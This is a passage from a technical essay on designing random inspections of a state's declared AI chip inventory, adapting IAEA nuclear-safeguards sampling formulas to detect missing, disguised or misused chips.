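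The next table shows what happens to the four allocations when the true errors differ from those the inspectorate expected.

| True errors, newest to oldest class | Best possible | Neyman for expected rates | Equal | Compute-weighted | By number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11% in every class | 6,050 | 6,380 | 6,700 | 6,050 | 7,740 |
| 4%, 1% and 0.5% | 8,330 | 10,020 | 10,540 | 8,860 | 13,050 |
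| 0.5%, 1% and 4%, plus 2,000 Blackwells declared as older chips | 8,070 | 9,190 | 8,440 | 12,020 | 8,300 |

Compute-weighted allocation does well in the first two rows, where all the false chips are missing, but badly in the last, where some are more powerful than declared. A Blackwell declared as an older chip has a gap of −2.2, more than seven times the size of the gap left by a missing older chip. If inspectors check 36 of 400,000 older chips, finding a single disguised Blackwell would change the estimate by more than 24,000 H100e. The inspectorate therefore has to consider what kind of errors it expects as well as how often they occur.

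Tests in other fields also suggest that it is hard to do much better than a simple allocation. Fogliato and colleagues found that stratifying with proportional allocation was consistently reliable for estimating the accuracy of image classifiers, and that Neyman allocation only sometimes improved on it.

### Pilot samples and waves

Neyman suggested estimating the standard deviations with a preliminary survey. This works for measurements that vary from item to item, such as income or rainfall, but nearly all chips have a gap of exactly zero.

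Suppose the inspectorate spends 60 of its 300 checks on a pilot, with 20 in each class. The pilot has a 33 percent chance of finding no false chips, in which case the formula can't be used to divide the remaining checks, and a 41 percent chance of finding false chips only in the older class. In the second case, the formula would assign all 240 remaining checks to older chips, and the true standard error would be about 11,650, twice that of the best allocation. To estimate a rate of 0.5 percent with a standard error half as large as the rate, inspectors would need about 800 Blackwell checks, far more than their whole budget.

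Experimenters face the same difficulty when they use a pilot to decide how many people to put in the treatment and control groups. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) traces the loss to trusting a small estimate of the standard deviation, even when the true variance is not large. A group whose pilot results happen to be nearly identical gets almost no one in the main experiment. The paper also discusses trimming the allocation, which prevents such extreme splits.

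Cai and Rafi (2022) showed in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. They advise against it if the groups have similar variances or if the outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur more often than in a bell curve. Both conditions hold in the chip example. An equal split gives a standard error within 2 percent of the lowest possible, and the gaps are heavy-tailed. Kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, is 3 for a bell curve and about 198 for a class in which 0.5 percent of chips are missing.

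Another approach is to sample in several waves and recalculate the allocation after each, since the estimates of the standard deviations should improve as results accumulate. In *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R*, Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) describe software for this and recommend it for medical studies in which a laboratory test is expensive but basic patient data are cheap.

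But later waves can't undo an early mistake. In one example, which uses measurements of iris flowers, the first wave takes 16 flowers from a species that should have supplied only 9 of the final 40, leaving 24 for the other two species instead of 31. An inspectorate that sampled in waves should therefore start with an allocation that would be reasonable on its own, and change it gradually.

Chip inspectors could treat each year as a wave. But with 110 Blackwell checks a year and an error rate of 0.5 percent, they would find about one false Blackwell every two years, so the chips would no longer be new by the time inspectors could estimate the rate.

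### Adaptive allocation

Recent methods decide where to make each check after seeing the result of the last one. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) introduces one for testing AI models when a person has to label each example. The method begins with a few checks in each stratum and keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's unknown variance. Before every further check, it draws a random value from each distribution, calculates how much one more check in that stratum would reduce the overall variance if the value were correct, and chooses the stratum with the largest reduction. A stratum with few checks has a wide distribution, so the method will sometimes draw a high value for it and check it again, even if its results have all been the same.

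Morikawa and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives. Equal allocation does not use the variances. The two-stage method estimates them once from a pilot, and the greedy method updates its estimates after each check but treats them as exact. H-CLIP-OGD, a gradient method, adjusts each stratum's chance of receiving the next check in small steps and keeps it above zero. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of a Neyman allocation based on the true variances, so 1 is ideal. The ranges cover budgets from 100 to 2,000 checks.

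| Method | Simulated continuous losses | Simulated yes-or-no errors | Misclassified online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| H-CLIP-OGD | 1.12–1.45 | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Two-stage | 2.2–3.9 | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Greedy | 1.7–2.4 | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

Values slightly below 1 probably reflect chance in the simulations. The two-stage and greedy methods, which rely on early estimates, did very badly in both tests with yes-or-no results, the tests most similar to chip checks. With the online comments, they fell further behind as the budget grew. With a budget of 2,000 checks, the greedy method put 1,506 in one of the five strata. The ideal number for that stratum was 703, and TS-Neyman put 695 there.

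TS-Neyman did best overall, although H-CLIP-OGD nearly matched it on the online comments. Equal allocation never did very badly. On the online comments, its mean squared error was at most 21 percent above the ideal, so its standard error was at most about 10 percent higher.

These tests also had more errors to learn from than a chip inspection would. The lowest error rate in any yes-or-no stratum was about 2 percent, four times the Blackwell rate in the example. As long as every result in a stratum is zero, the distribution of its variance depends only on the number of checks and on the starting assumptions. Inspectors would often get only zeros from Blackwells, so their starting assumptions would largely determine how many Blackwells they checked.

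Practical limits are easier to work around. The theory assumes that inspectors have each result before they draw the next chip, so following it exactly could mean traveling back and forth across the country. They could instead choose a batch of chips for each trip, although Morikawa and colleagues caution that batches and delayed results can affect the early allocations.

### An opponent who reacts

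The theory behind TS-Neyman also assumes that every stratum has a fixed variance and that each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Checking one comment doesn't change whether others are misclassified, but an inspected state can see which chips inspectors choose and then decide which ones to remove.

A state could exploit an adaptive rule by keeping its Blackwells in perfect order for several years. The rule would then move checks elsewhere because the gaps for Blackwells hardly varied. If only 20 checks remained in the class when the state removed 4,000 Blackwells, the standard error from that class alone would be about 15,700 H100e, more than the 10,000 H100e removed. The state could speed this up by leaving harmless errors among its older chips to attract checks. A pilot or a series of waves has the same weakness, because all of these methods use past results to predict errors that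 the state can change.

Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of checks in each stratum for evaluations that matter for safety or policy. That would limit the damage, but the inspectorate still needs a way to allocate its remaining checks without guessing how the state will behave.

Compute-weighted allocation has this property when the false chips are missing. Write G<sub>h</sub> for the H100e missing from class h, which equals N<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub>p<sub>h</sub>. When false chips are rare, 1 − p<sub>h</sub> is close to 1, so the variance is approximately

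$$V \approx \sum_h \frac{N_hx_h}{n_h}\,G_h$$

The fraction is the amount of declared computing power that one check represents. Under compute-weighted allocation, it is 3,333 H100e in every class, so the variance depends on how much computing power is missing in total and hardly at all on which classes it is missing from. Under any other allocation, one check represents more than that in at least one class, and a state that wanted to make the estimate as uncertain as possible would take chips from that class. A state might well want an uncertain estimate because it could blame the result on bad luck in the sample.

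If the whole gap of 11,100 H100e were Blackwells, the standard error would be about 6,000 under compute-weighted allocation, 7,000 under the Neyman allocation for the expected rates, and 9,400 under allocation by number of chips. Compute-weighted allocation is therefore safer for estimating missing computing power against a state that reacts, though it is slightly less precise when the expected rates are right. It needs more checks of older chips if the state may be hiding Blackwells among them.

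## Dividing the sample to detect missing or hidden chips

Three hundred checks can only estimate the gap in the example inventory to within about 11,000 H100e, which is too imprecise to prove that 10,000 are missing. The same checks could still find one of the empty slots. *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) distinguishes these two tasks. In variables sampling, inspectors measure how far their findings differ from the declaration and test whether measurement error could explain the difference. In attributes sampling, they look for differences so obvious that a false alarm is impossible.

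The IAEA's 1982 manual gives a formula for how many items nuclear inspectors should check in each stratum when they use attributes sampling. The formula works for chips with little change.

### The formula

Suppose a class has N<sub>h</sub> chips of x<sub>h</sub> H100e each. A state that wants to take M H100e from this class will empty as few slots as possible, since each emptied slot gives inspectors another chance to catch it. It therefore needs M/x<sub>h</sub> false chips.

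If inspectors check n<sub>h</sub> chips at random, any one false chip escapes with probability 1 − n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub>. The chance that all of them escape is about

$$\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)^{M/x_h}$$

The exact chance is slightly lower. Once one false chip has escaped, all n<sub>h</sub> checks must fall on the other N<sub>h</sub> − 1 chips, so the next false chip is a little less likely to escape. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n<sub>h</sub> gives the manual's formula:

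$$n_h=N_h\left(1-\beta^{x_h/M}\right)$$

In one of the manual's examples, a stratum has 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the goal quantity is 1,500 kilograms. A diverter would have to falsify 75 items to obtain that amount. Inspectors need 470 checks, rounded up, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

For the chip inventory, with β at 0.05 and M at 10,000 H100e, the formula gives 149.7 checks for Blackwells, 113.8 for the H100 class and 35.9 for older chips. These round up to 150, 114 and 36, which total the 300 checks available.

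### Spreading the missing chips across classes

Each of these sample sizes gives a 95 percent chance of detection if the state takes the whole goal quantity from one class. The IAEA's manual proves that taking a little from each class instead doesn't help the state escape detection overall, even though its chance of escaping in any one class would be much higher than 5 percent.

Let G<sub>h</sub> be the H100e that the state takes from class h. It needs G<sub>h</sub>/x<sub>h</sub> false chips there. The formula makes 1 − n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub> equal to β<sup>x<sub>h</sub>/M</sup>, so the chance that all the false chips in the class escape is

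$$\left(\beta^{x_h/M}\right)^{G_h/x_h}=\beta^{G_h/M}$$

The computing power per chip has canceled out. To escape altogether, the state has to escape in every class, so the chances multiply and the exponents add:

$$\beta^{G_1/M}\times\beta^{G_2/M}\times\beta^{G_3/M}=\beta^{(G_1+G_2+G_3)/M}=\beta$$

For example, suppose the state takes 4,000 H100e of Blackwells, 4,000 of H100-class chips and 2,000 of older chips. The chance of detection is 70 percent in each of the first two classes and 45 percent in the third, but the chance of finding at least one false chip across the three classes is 95 percent.

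The manual tests the proof on a fuel fabrication plant with seven strata and a goal quantity of 1,500 kilograms. Each of the last three columns describes one way of taking that amount, listing the kilograms taken from each stratum and the chance that inspectors find nothing there.

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Checks | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
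| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 kg: 0.302 | 400 kg: 0.450 | 760 kg: 0.219 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 kg: 0.301 | 1,000 kg: 0.136 | 220 kg: 0.644 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.43 | 3 | 120 kg: 0.741 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 kg: 0.846 | 0 | 280 kg: 0.557 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 kg: 0.904 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 kg: 0.811 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 kg: 0.778 | 0 | 200 kg: 0.605 |
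| All | 67,730 | | 994 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

All three totals are slightly below 0.05 because inspectors round their sample sizes up. Rounding matters most in small strata such as stratum 3, which needs 2.4 checks and gets 3.

By the same algebra, a state that takes a tenth of the goal quantity has a 26 percent chance of being caught, and one that takes half has a 78 percent chance. If the state that took half takes the rest a year later, and inspectors draw a new sample each year, they have about a 99 percent chance of catching it by the end of the second year.

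### The best division against a state that knows it

The proof shows that the formula's sample sizes are good enough, but dividing the 300 checks differently might work better. The IAEA's manual treats the problem as a game in which the inspectorate chooses the sample sizes and the diverter chooses what to take.

When inspectors check only a small share of each class, the chance of escape is close to

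$$\exp\left(-\sum_h \frac{n_h}{N_hx_h}\,G_h\right)$$

The fraction is the number of checks per declared H100e in a class. The sum is the number of false chips inspectors can expect to find. A state that knows the sample sizes will keep the sum small by taking chips only from the class with the fewest checks per H100e.

The inspectorate should therefore raise the lowest of these rates as far as it can. The average over the whole inventory is 300 checks per 1,000,000 H100e, no matter how the inspectorate divides its 300 checks. The lowest rate can't be above this average, and it equals the average only if every class has the same rate. Equal rates make n<sub>h</sub> proportional to N<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub>, the computing power declared in the class, so the best defense is compute-weighted allocation.

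The state also has a strategy that works equally well however the checks are divided among the classes. It can take one percent of each class, which means 2,000 Blackwells, 3,800 H100-class chips and 4,000 older ones, totaling 10,000 H100e. Every check in any class then has a one percent chance of landing on a false chip. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9 percent. No division of the checks can therefore guarantee more than a 95.1 percent chance of detection, and compute-weighted allocation achieves almost exactly that.

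The manual's solution of the game simplifies, when M is a small part of the inventory, to

$$n_h=\frac{N_hx_h}{M}\,\ln\frac{1}{\beta}$$

For β = 0.05 the logarithm is almost 3, so an inspectorate needs three checks for every goal quantity in the inventory, or 300 checks for the 100 goal quantities in the example. An 80 percent chance of detection would take about 160 checks and a 99 percent chance about 460. The number of checks depends on the chips' combined computing power, not on how many chips there are. For the two largest strata in the fuel plant, the game gives 479 and 477 checks, close to the 470 and 475 from the first formula.

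Knowing these sample sizes doesn't help the state, so the inspectorate can publish them. It only has to keep secret which chips it will draw.

### Detection under four allocations

The table shows the chance of detection if the whole goal quantity is missing from one class. The four allocations are the ones used earlier to estimate the gap.

| Allocation | Checks (Blackwell-class, H100-class, older) | Missing from Blackwell-class | Missing from H100-class | Missing from older |
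|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-weighted | 150, 114, 36 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Neyman | 110, 117, 73 | 89.2% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 86.7% | 93.1% | over 99.9% |
| By number of chips | 61, 116, 123 | 70.8% | 95.5% | over 99.9% |

Allocating checks by number of chips is no better at detecting missing Blackwells than drawing 300 chips from the whole list without strata. It assigns 123 checks to older chips when 36 would be enough. Neyman allocation also assigns more checks to older chips than necessary, because it assumes that operators lose track of those chips more often. It gives the state an 11 percent chance of avoiding detection when Blackwells are missing, more than twice the 5 percent limit.

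Compute-weighted allocation is also nearly as precise as Neyman allocation when the false chips are missing, so an inspectorate can use it both to estimate the gap and to detect a loss.

A critic could object that the model treats 33,334 older chips and 4,000 Blackwells as equally attractive to a cheater. Satellites and electricity records would be more likely to reveal the older chips, which would take up far more space and need a data center drawing about 27 megawatts, compared with 10 for the Blackwells.

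The objection is reasonable, but acting on it would gain little. Moving ten checks from older chips to Blackwells would raise the chance of detection for Blackwells from 95 to 96 percent but lower it for older chips from 96 to 90 percent. Checks of older chips are also the only way to find Blackwells that the state has declared as older chips, and finding these takes more checks than finding missing chips.

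### Why the cost of a check drops out

To estimate a total, inspectors should sample less from strata where each check takes more effort. The IAEA's manual also solves the detection game for strata that differ in effort per check, but there, once M and β are fixed, the best sample sizes are the same whether a check takes ten minutes or a day.

The variance of an estimate is a sum over the classes, so the inspectorate can accept more error in a class that is expensive to inspect and make up for it in a cheaper one. This doesn't work against a state that chooses where to cheat. If the inspectorate checks an expensive class less often, the state will take chips from that class, and extra checks elsewhere won't find them.

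The chance of detection the inspectorate can afford still depends on the cost of the checks. Suppose again that an older chip costs twice as much to check as any other. The 150, 114 and 36 checks would then cost as much as 336 ordinary checks. If the budget covers only 300, the inspectorate should reduce all three samples by the same proportion, to 134, 102 and 32, which would give it at least a 93 percent chance of detection in every class.

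The cost rule for estimating totals would instead give 143, 109 and 24 checks for the same money. The chance of detection would rise to 94 percent for Blackwells but fall to 88 percent for older chips.

### What inspectors do after finding a false chip

The IAEA's manual counts a single false item as detection because this keeps the sample as small as possible. For chips, that rule would flag many honest mistakes. If 0.5, 1 and 4 percent of the chips in the three classes are missing because of poor records, the compute-weighted sample has a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the error rates were a tenth as high, the chance would still be about 28 percent.

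Avenhaus and Canty's assumption of no false alarms holds only in a narrow sense, because an empty slot proves that the declaration is wrong but not that anyone is cheating.

The manual mentions three possible responses. Inspectors could check the whole stratum, which the manual describes as usually impossible. Inspectors could also let the operator correct its records, then return soon afterward. The third response, which the manual describes as the most likely, is to estimate how much the errors could amount to.

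For chips, a fourth response would often be better, which is to draw a second sample from the same class immediately. If one Blackwell in the first 150 is missing and only a handful are missing in total, a second draw of 150 will almost certainly find no others. If 4,000 are missing, the second draw has a 95 percent chance of finding another. The inspectorate would need to reserve some staff time for this, and it should start the second draw before the state can refill the slots.

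### Chips that differ within a class

The formula assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) wrote that this is generally untrue to some extent. They showed how to change the sample sizes when item weights cluster around a few values and when the weights are more scattered. Chips resemble the first case, since all chips of one model have the same rating.

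Variation helps the cheater, who can take the most powerful chips in the class and needs fewer of them than the average suggests. If x̄ is the average computing power of a chip in the class and x<sub>max</sub> is the highest, the chance of escape rises from β to about

$$\beta^{\bar{x}/x_{max}}$$

Suppose half of the older chips have 0.2 H100e each and half have 0.4, so the average is still 0.3. The state can then reach the goal quantity with 25,000 of the stronger chips instead of 33,334, and the chance of detection with 36 checks falls from 96 to 90 percent. The loss is larger if the inspectorate puts very different chips in one class. If it merged the Blackwells and the H100-class chips and checked 264 of the 580,000 at random, it would have an 84 percent chance of detecting 4,000 missing Blackwells.

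Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, examined the same problem for a diverter who empties as few items as possible. They treated each item's contents as random, so the number of items the diverter must empty and the sample size inspectors need are also random. A chip inspectorate has an easier task because it can look up every declared model's rating and calculate exactly how few chips a diverter would need.

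One remedy is to use the highest rating in each class instead of the average. In the example with older chips, this would raise the sample from 36 to 48. Dividing the class in two would also work.

As a third remedy, which needs no extra checks, the inspectorate can make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its declared computing power, so that a chip with 0.4 H100e is twice as likely to be drawn as one with 0.2. Auditors choose invoices similarly, by picking random dollars from the total and examining the invoices that contain them. Each check of the older class would then have a one-in-twelve chance of selecting a false chip, whichever older chips the state took, because 10,000 H100e is a twelfth of the class's computing power. However, this method is more vulnerable to false declarations, since a state can make a chip less likely to be drawn by understating its power.

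### Partial falsification

Nuclear inspectors also have to look for partial losses, which a quick test may miss. The IAEA's manual gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right, which might reveal only losses of more than half. A diverter who knows this will take a little less than half from each of many containers.

Inspectors therefore use a second, more accurate test on a smaller sample. If the quick test misses any loss below a share γ of an item's contents, the diverter needs at least M/(γx<sub>h</sub>) items, and the accurate test needs a sample of

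$$N_h\left(1-\beta^{\gamma x_h/M}\right)$$

If the quick test misses losses below 20 percent, inspectors also need 96 accurate measurements in the stratum that needed 470 quick checks. This second sample is smaller because a diverter who keeps each loss below 20 percent has to falsify five times as many items.

The closest equivalent for chips would be to replace a Blackwell with an undeclared H100 and copy the serial number. Each replacement removes 1.5 H100e from a slot that should contain 2.5, so γ is 0.6 and the state needs 6,667 replacements to reach the goal quantity. A timed benchmark would detect replacements that a serial number check would miss. The formula gives 90 benchmarks. Inspectors could confirm that all 150 sampled Blackwells are present and, if they don't have time to benchmark them all, run the benchmark on a random 90.

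Real instruments have no fixed threshold at which they go from missing every loss to catching every loss. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021) simulated inspections to test assumptions like this one. They also used measurements from a handheld radiation detector to see how its performance changed as plates were removed from reactor fuel elements. When they dropped the assumption that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item, they found that the effectiveness of tests for partial losses was complicated. A chip inspectorate could run a similar trial by replacing some of the chips in a test rack and recording how many of the replacements its inspectors found.

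The hardest losses to find are tiny ones spread over many items, because each is too small to fail a test of a single item. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) studied adding up the differences for all sampled items in a stratum, which detects these losses better. Chip inspectors have little need for this method, since a state can't take tiny amounts from a chip.

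### Small strata

Three random checks are enough to detect the loss of 4,000 of the 6,000 military Blackwells, but not if the state also took chips from other strata. The next table uses the six-stratum layout. Its third column gives, for each stratum, the smallest sample that has at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 H100e from that stratum alone. The last column uses the IAEA's formula.

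| Stratum | Chips | Enough for a loss from this stratum alone | IAEA formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Blackwell-class | 194,000 | 144 | 146 |
| Civilian H100-class | 370,000 | 110 | 111 |
| Civilian older | 390,000 | 34 | 36 |
| Military Blackwell-class | 6,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Military H100-class | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Military older | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 980,000 | 292 | 302 |

The military H100-class stratum contains exactly 10,000 H100e, which is the goal quantity. A state that took the whole goal quantity from this stratum would have to empty every slot, so one check would be enough to detect it. The older military chips total only 3,000 H100e, so no state could take 10,000 from them.

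A sensible state would take chips from several small strata at once. It could take all 10,000 of the older military chips, which nobody checks, along with 5,500 military H100-class chips and 600 military Blackwells. Together these amount to 10,000 H100e. The single H100-class check would have a 45 percent chance of missing the loss and the three Blackwell checks a 73 percent chance, so the state would have a 33 percent chance of escaping detection. Every stratum meets the 95 percent standard by itself, but the inspection as a whole has only a 67 percent chance of detecting this loss.

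The ten extra checks in the last column raise that chance to at least 95 percent, because the proof about spreading losses applies to the formula's sample sizes. An inspectorate limited to 300 checks could divide them among the six strata as 144, 110, 35, 5, 3 and 3. Each stratum would still get at least three checks, and the chance of detection would stay at about 95 percent however the state spreads its loss.

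The IAEA's manual itself warns that the simple formula gives larger samples than necessary when false items would make up much of a stratum. It offers a finer formula for such cases:

$$n_h=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\beta^{x_h/M}\right)\left(2N_h-\frac{M}{x_h}+1\right)$$

This gives 3 checks instead of 5 for the military Blackwells. That saves effort when each stratum is a separate problem, but an inspectorate worried about combined losses across strata should keep the larger samples.

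Bevill and colleagues found the same weakness in nuclear inspection plans. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, the lowest chance of detecting a loss from any single stratum was 13.2 percent, but it fell to 11.2 percent when the diverter could take material from more than one stratum. In a plutonium example with four small strata, it fell from 90.8 to 84.6 percent.

Part of the reason in the uranium example is that the items are large. One cylinder of enriched uranium supplies up to 0.8 of a significant quantity, so a diverter using only enriched uranium needs a second cylinder. Bevill and colleagues found that the diverter's best strategy was to take almost 0.8 from the enriched stratum and the rest from depleted uranium. Each chip is too small a share of a 10,000 H100e goal quantity for this to matter.

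The worst combination had to be found by computation, because partial losses and several measuring methods make the chance of detection jump as the amounts change. Bevill and colleagues first tried every combination on a grid, which took 810,000 calculations for three strata. They then combined two strata at a time and discarded every combination that gave the diverter no more material and no better chance of escape than another. This found the same answer about 50 times faster. They suggest such calculations could eventually help the IAEA move its checks to where they are most useful. For chips, where a check usually has a yes-or-no result, the formula's sample sizes are already close to the best possible.

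### Missing chips at a single site

All these chances of detection depend on drawing chips at random from the whole class. Inspectors will want to save travel by checking many chips at each of a few data centers, but this can lower their chance of detection. Suppose that the 200,000 Blackwells are at 50 sites with 4,000 each, and the state removes all the chips from one site. If inspectors visit 15 random sites and check ten Blackwells at each, they still make 150 checks, but their chance of detection is only 30 percent.

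If inspectors draw 150 Blackwells from the whole list, they will have to visit about 48 of the 50 sites, usually to check only a few chips at each, so travel will probably cost more than the checks. Visiting fewer sites would save money, but it would give the state places where it could remove chips without being caught.

Sorting the list by site and drawing one Blackwell from each of 150 equal blocks of about 1,333 chips helps detect this kind of theft. A site emptied of 4,000 chips would cover at least two whole blocks, so inspectors would be certain to find an empty slot. If the state instead spread its 4,000 missing chips evenly over the list, the chance of detection would still be 95 percent.

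### Looking for traces of a training run

A state could also break an agreement without moving a chip, by using declared chips for a forbidden training run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to find evidence of such a run. In his proposal, software built into each chip saves a record of whichever model is in its memory at random times. Inspectors later choose random chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the records and check for tampering. The developer then has to show which training run produced each record.

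The number of chips to examine in each monitoring period is

$$s\ge\frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-qK/C)}$$

Here p is the desired chance of detection, C is the number of chips, T is the length of the forbidden run in days, and T<sub>m</sub> is the length of a monitoring period. K is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. It equals H/(aT) if the run takes H operations and one chip can perform a of them in a day. Each chip saves f records a day on average, so the chance that it saves at least one during a monitoring period is q = 1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>.

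Shavit defines H as the amount of training beyond the legal limit. A record saved before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. He guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit.

The formula closely resembles the ones for missing chips. Suppose the example's computing power consisted of a million H100s and a state used 10,000 of them for 30 days of forbidden training, about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting this with monthly inspections and one record every ten days, inspectors would need to examine 314 chips a month. This is slightly more than the 300 checks for 10,000 missing H100s, because about 5 percent of the chips used for the training would have saved no record.

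But an inspectorate looking for training runs needs more than one 314-chip inspection a year. A goal quantity of missing chips is an amount of hardware, but a state can do the same training with fewer chips by taking longer. Over a whole year it would need only 822 chips, and a single inspection would have about a 23 percent chance of finding one of them. Monthly inspections would examine about 3,800 chips a year and catch slow runs about as reliably as fast ones, since the chips in a slow run could be sampled every month.

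The two methods also need different equipment. Inspectors can look for missing chips today if they have a list of serial numbers that are hard to forge. Shavit's method needs secure software that saves the records, and he notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. His method can detect misuse of chips that are where the state declared them, which an inventory check would miss. If a chip has the security features, inspectors could confirm its identity and read its records on the same visit.

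Shavit treats all chips as equally powerful, but in a mixed inventory, a state could do the 30-day run on 4,000 Blackwells instead of 10,000 H100s. Inspectors looking for traces of training should therefore allocate their checks by computing power too.

He also considers several companies or countries that each contribute a few chips to the same forbidden run. An inspectorate that looked at only one of them would have little chance of detecting the run, so he proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock. He estimates that 232 inspectors could then detect a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations among 10 million advanced chips. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumes that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators brought the chips to a central place.

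The proof about spreading losses across strata also applies to missing chips, with each country as a stratum. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 2,000 goal quantities of 10,000 H100e each. At three checks per goal quantity, inspectors would make 6,000 checks worldwide, including 300 in a country with a million H100e. If every country's sample were proportional to its computing power, a group of states that jointly hid 10,000 H100e would have the same 5 percent chance of escaping detection as one state acting alone.

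## How false labels weaken detection, and how to design against them

Under compute-weighted allocation, inspectors check one Blackwell-class chip in every 1,333 and one older chip in every 11,111. The lower rate for older chips is safe against theft because a state would have to remove about eight times as many of them to reach the goal quantity. But that rate is too low if the state can list Blackwells as older chips, because inspectors would then check them at the older-chip rate despite their greater computing power.

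### What a false class label hides

Each Blackwell declared as an older chip hides 2.2 H100e, so the state needs 4,546 of them to hide the goal quantity. The inspectorate makes 36 checks among the 400,000 chips declared as older, so the chance that it finds none of the disguised ones is

$$\left(1-\frac{4{,}546}{400{,}000}\right)^{36}\approx 0.66$$

The chance of detection is therefore 34 percent instead of the planned 95.

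Smaller lies also weaken detection, but by less. If the state declares H100-class chips as older ones, each hides 0.7 H100e and the chance of detection is 73 percent. In general, if inspectors plan for a loss of x per item and each false item hides d, the chance of escaping detection rises from β to about β<sup>x/d</sup>. For chips declared as older ones, x/d can be 0.3/2.2, or less than one-seventh.

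The table shows how well different allocations would detect three ways of reaching the goal quantity. The last two rows are explained below.

| Allocation | Checks (Blackwell-class, H100-class, older) | Blackwells missing | Blackwells declared as H100-class | Blackwells declared as older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-weighted | 150, 114, 36 | 95% | 87% | 34% |
| Neyman | 110, 117, 73 | 89% | 87% | 57% |
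| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| By number of chips | 61, 116, 123 | 71% | 87% | 75% |
| Best 300 checks against false labels | 77, 88, 135 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Largest hidden amount | 150, 171, 264 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Compute-weighted allocation worked best when every label was true, but with false labels its lowest chance of detection is the lowest in the table. An inspectorate that ignored the classes and drew 300 chips from the whole list would have at least a 71 percent chance of detecting each of these violations. If inspectors can't stop a state from lying about a chip's class, sampling the classes at very different rates is worse than not using classes.

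A state might prefer disguising a chip to leaving it off the list because a disguised chip can stay in a declared data center, with power, cooling and staff. Inspectors might find an unlisted chip in the same room when they count the servers, so the state would need a secret site for it.

### Planning for the most that one item can hide

The IAEA's formula for sample sizes assumes that the most a diverter can take from an item is its average declared content, x<sub>h</sub>. That is reasonable for a container of uranium, which can't lose more than it holds, but it fails for a chip that may be stronger than declared.

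The remedy is to replace x<sub>h</sub> with d<sub>h</sub>, the most that one item in the stratum could lose or hide:

$$n_h=N_h\left(1-\beta^{d_h/M}\right)$$

An empty Blackwell slot means a loss of 2.5 H100e, so d<sub>h</sub> is 2.5. An H100-class slot could be missing 1.0 H100e if it is empty, or contain an undeclared 1.5 if it holds a Blackwell chip. For an older slot, the figures are 0.3 and 2.2. In both cases d<sub>h</sub> is the larger figure, 1.5 for H100-class slots and 2.2 for older ones. With β at 0.05 and M at 10,000, the formula gives 150 checks for Blackwell slots, 171 for H100-class slots and 264 for older slots, or 585 in total.

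The proof that a state gains nothing by spreading its violation across classes still holds when d<sub>h</sub> replaces x<sub>h</sub>. The 585 checks therefore restore a 95 percent chance of detecting any mixture of missing and disguised chips.

Putting military and civilian chips in separate strata barely increases the number of checks. The six-stratum layout needs 587 checks. Of these, 7 are for older military chips, which needed only 1 when inspectors were looking for theft alone.

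An inspectorate limited to 300 checks should divide them in proportion to N<sub>h</sub>d<sub>h</sub>, which gives 77 to Blackwell slots, 88 to H100-class slots and 135 to older ones. The chance of detection is then about 79 percent for all three violations in the table. No other division can guarantee more, because the state could falsify about 0.51 percent of every class, and a check in any class would then have the same chance of finding a false item. The state would reach the goal quantity by emptying 1,026 Blackwell slots and putting Blackwells in 1,949 H100-class slots and 2,052 older ones.

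The rule depends on knowing the strongest chip that a state might disguise. Performance trends suggest that a chip with 10 H100e will come on the market within a few years. Each one declared as an older chip would hide 9.7 H100e, so the state would need to disguise only 1,031 of them. The 264 checks of older chips would have a 49 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need 1,161 checks to restore the 95 percent standard. The inspectorate should therefore recalculate d<sub>h</sub> when a new chip goes on sale, even if the inspected state has declared none. The IAEA's manual similarly advises inspectors who are unsure how large a loss a quick test might miss to assume a larger one, because the resulting sample will be too big rather than too small.

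### Two-step checks

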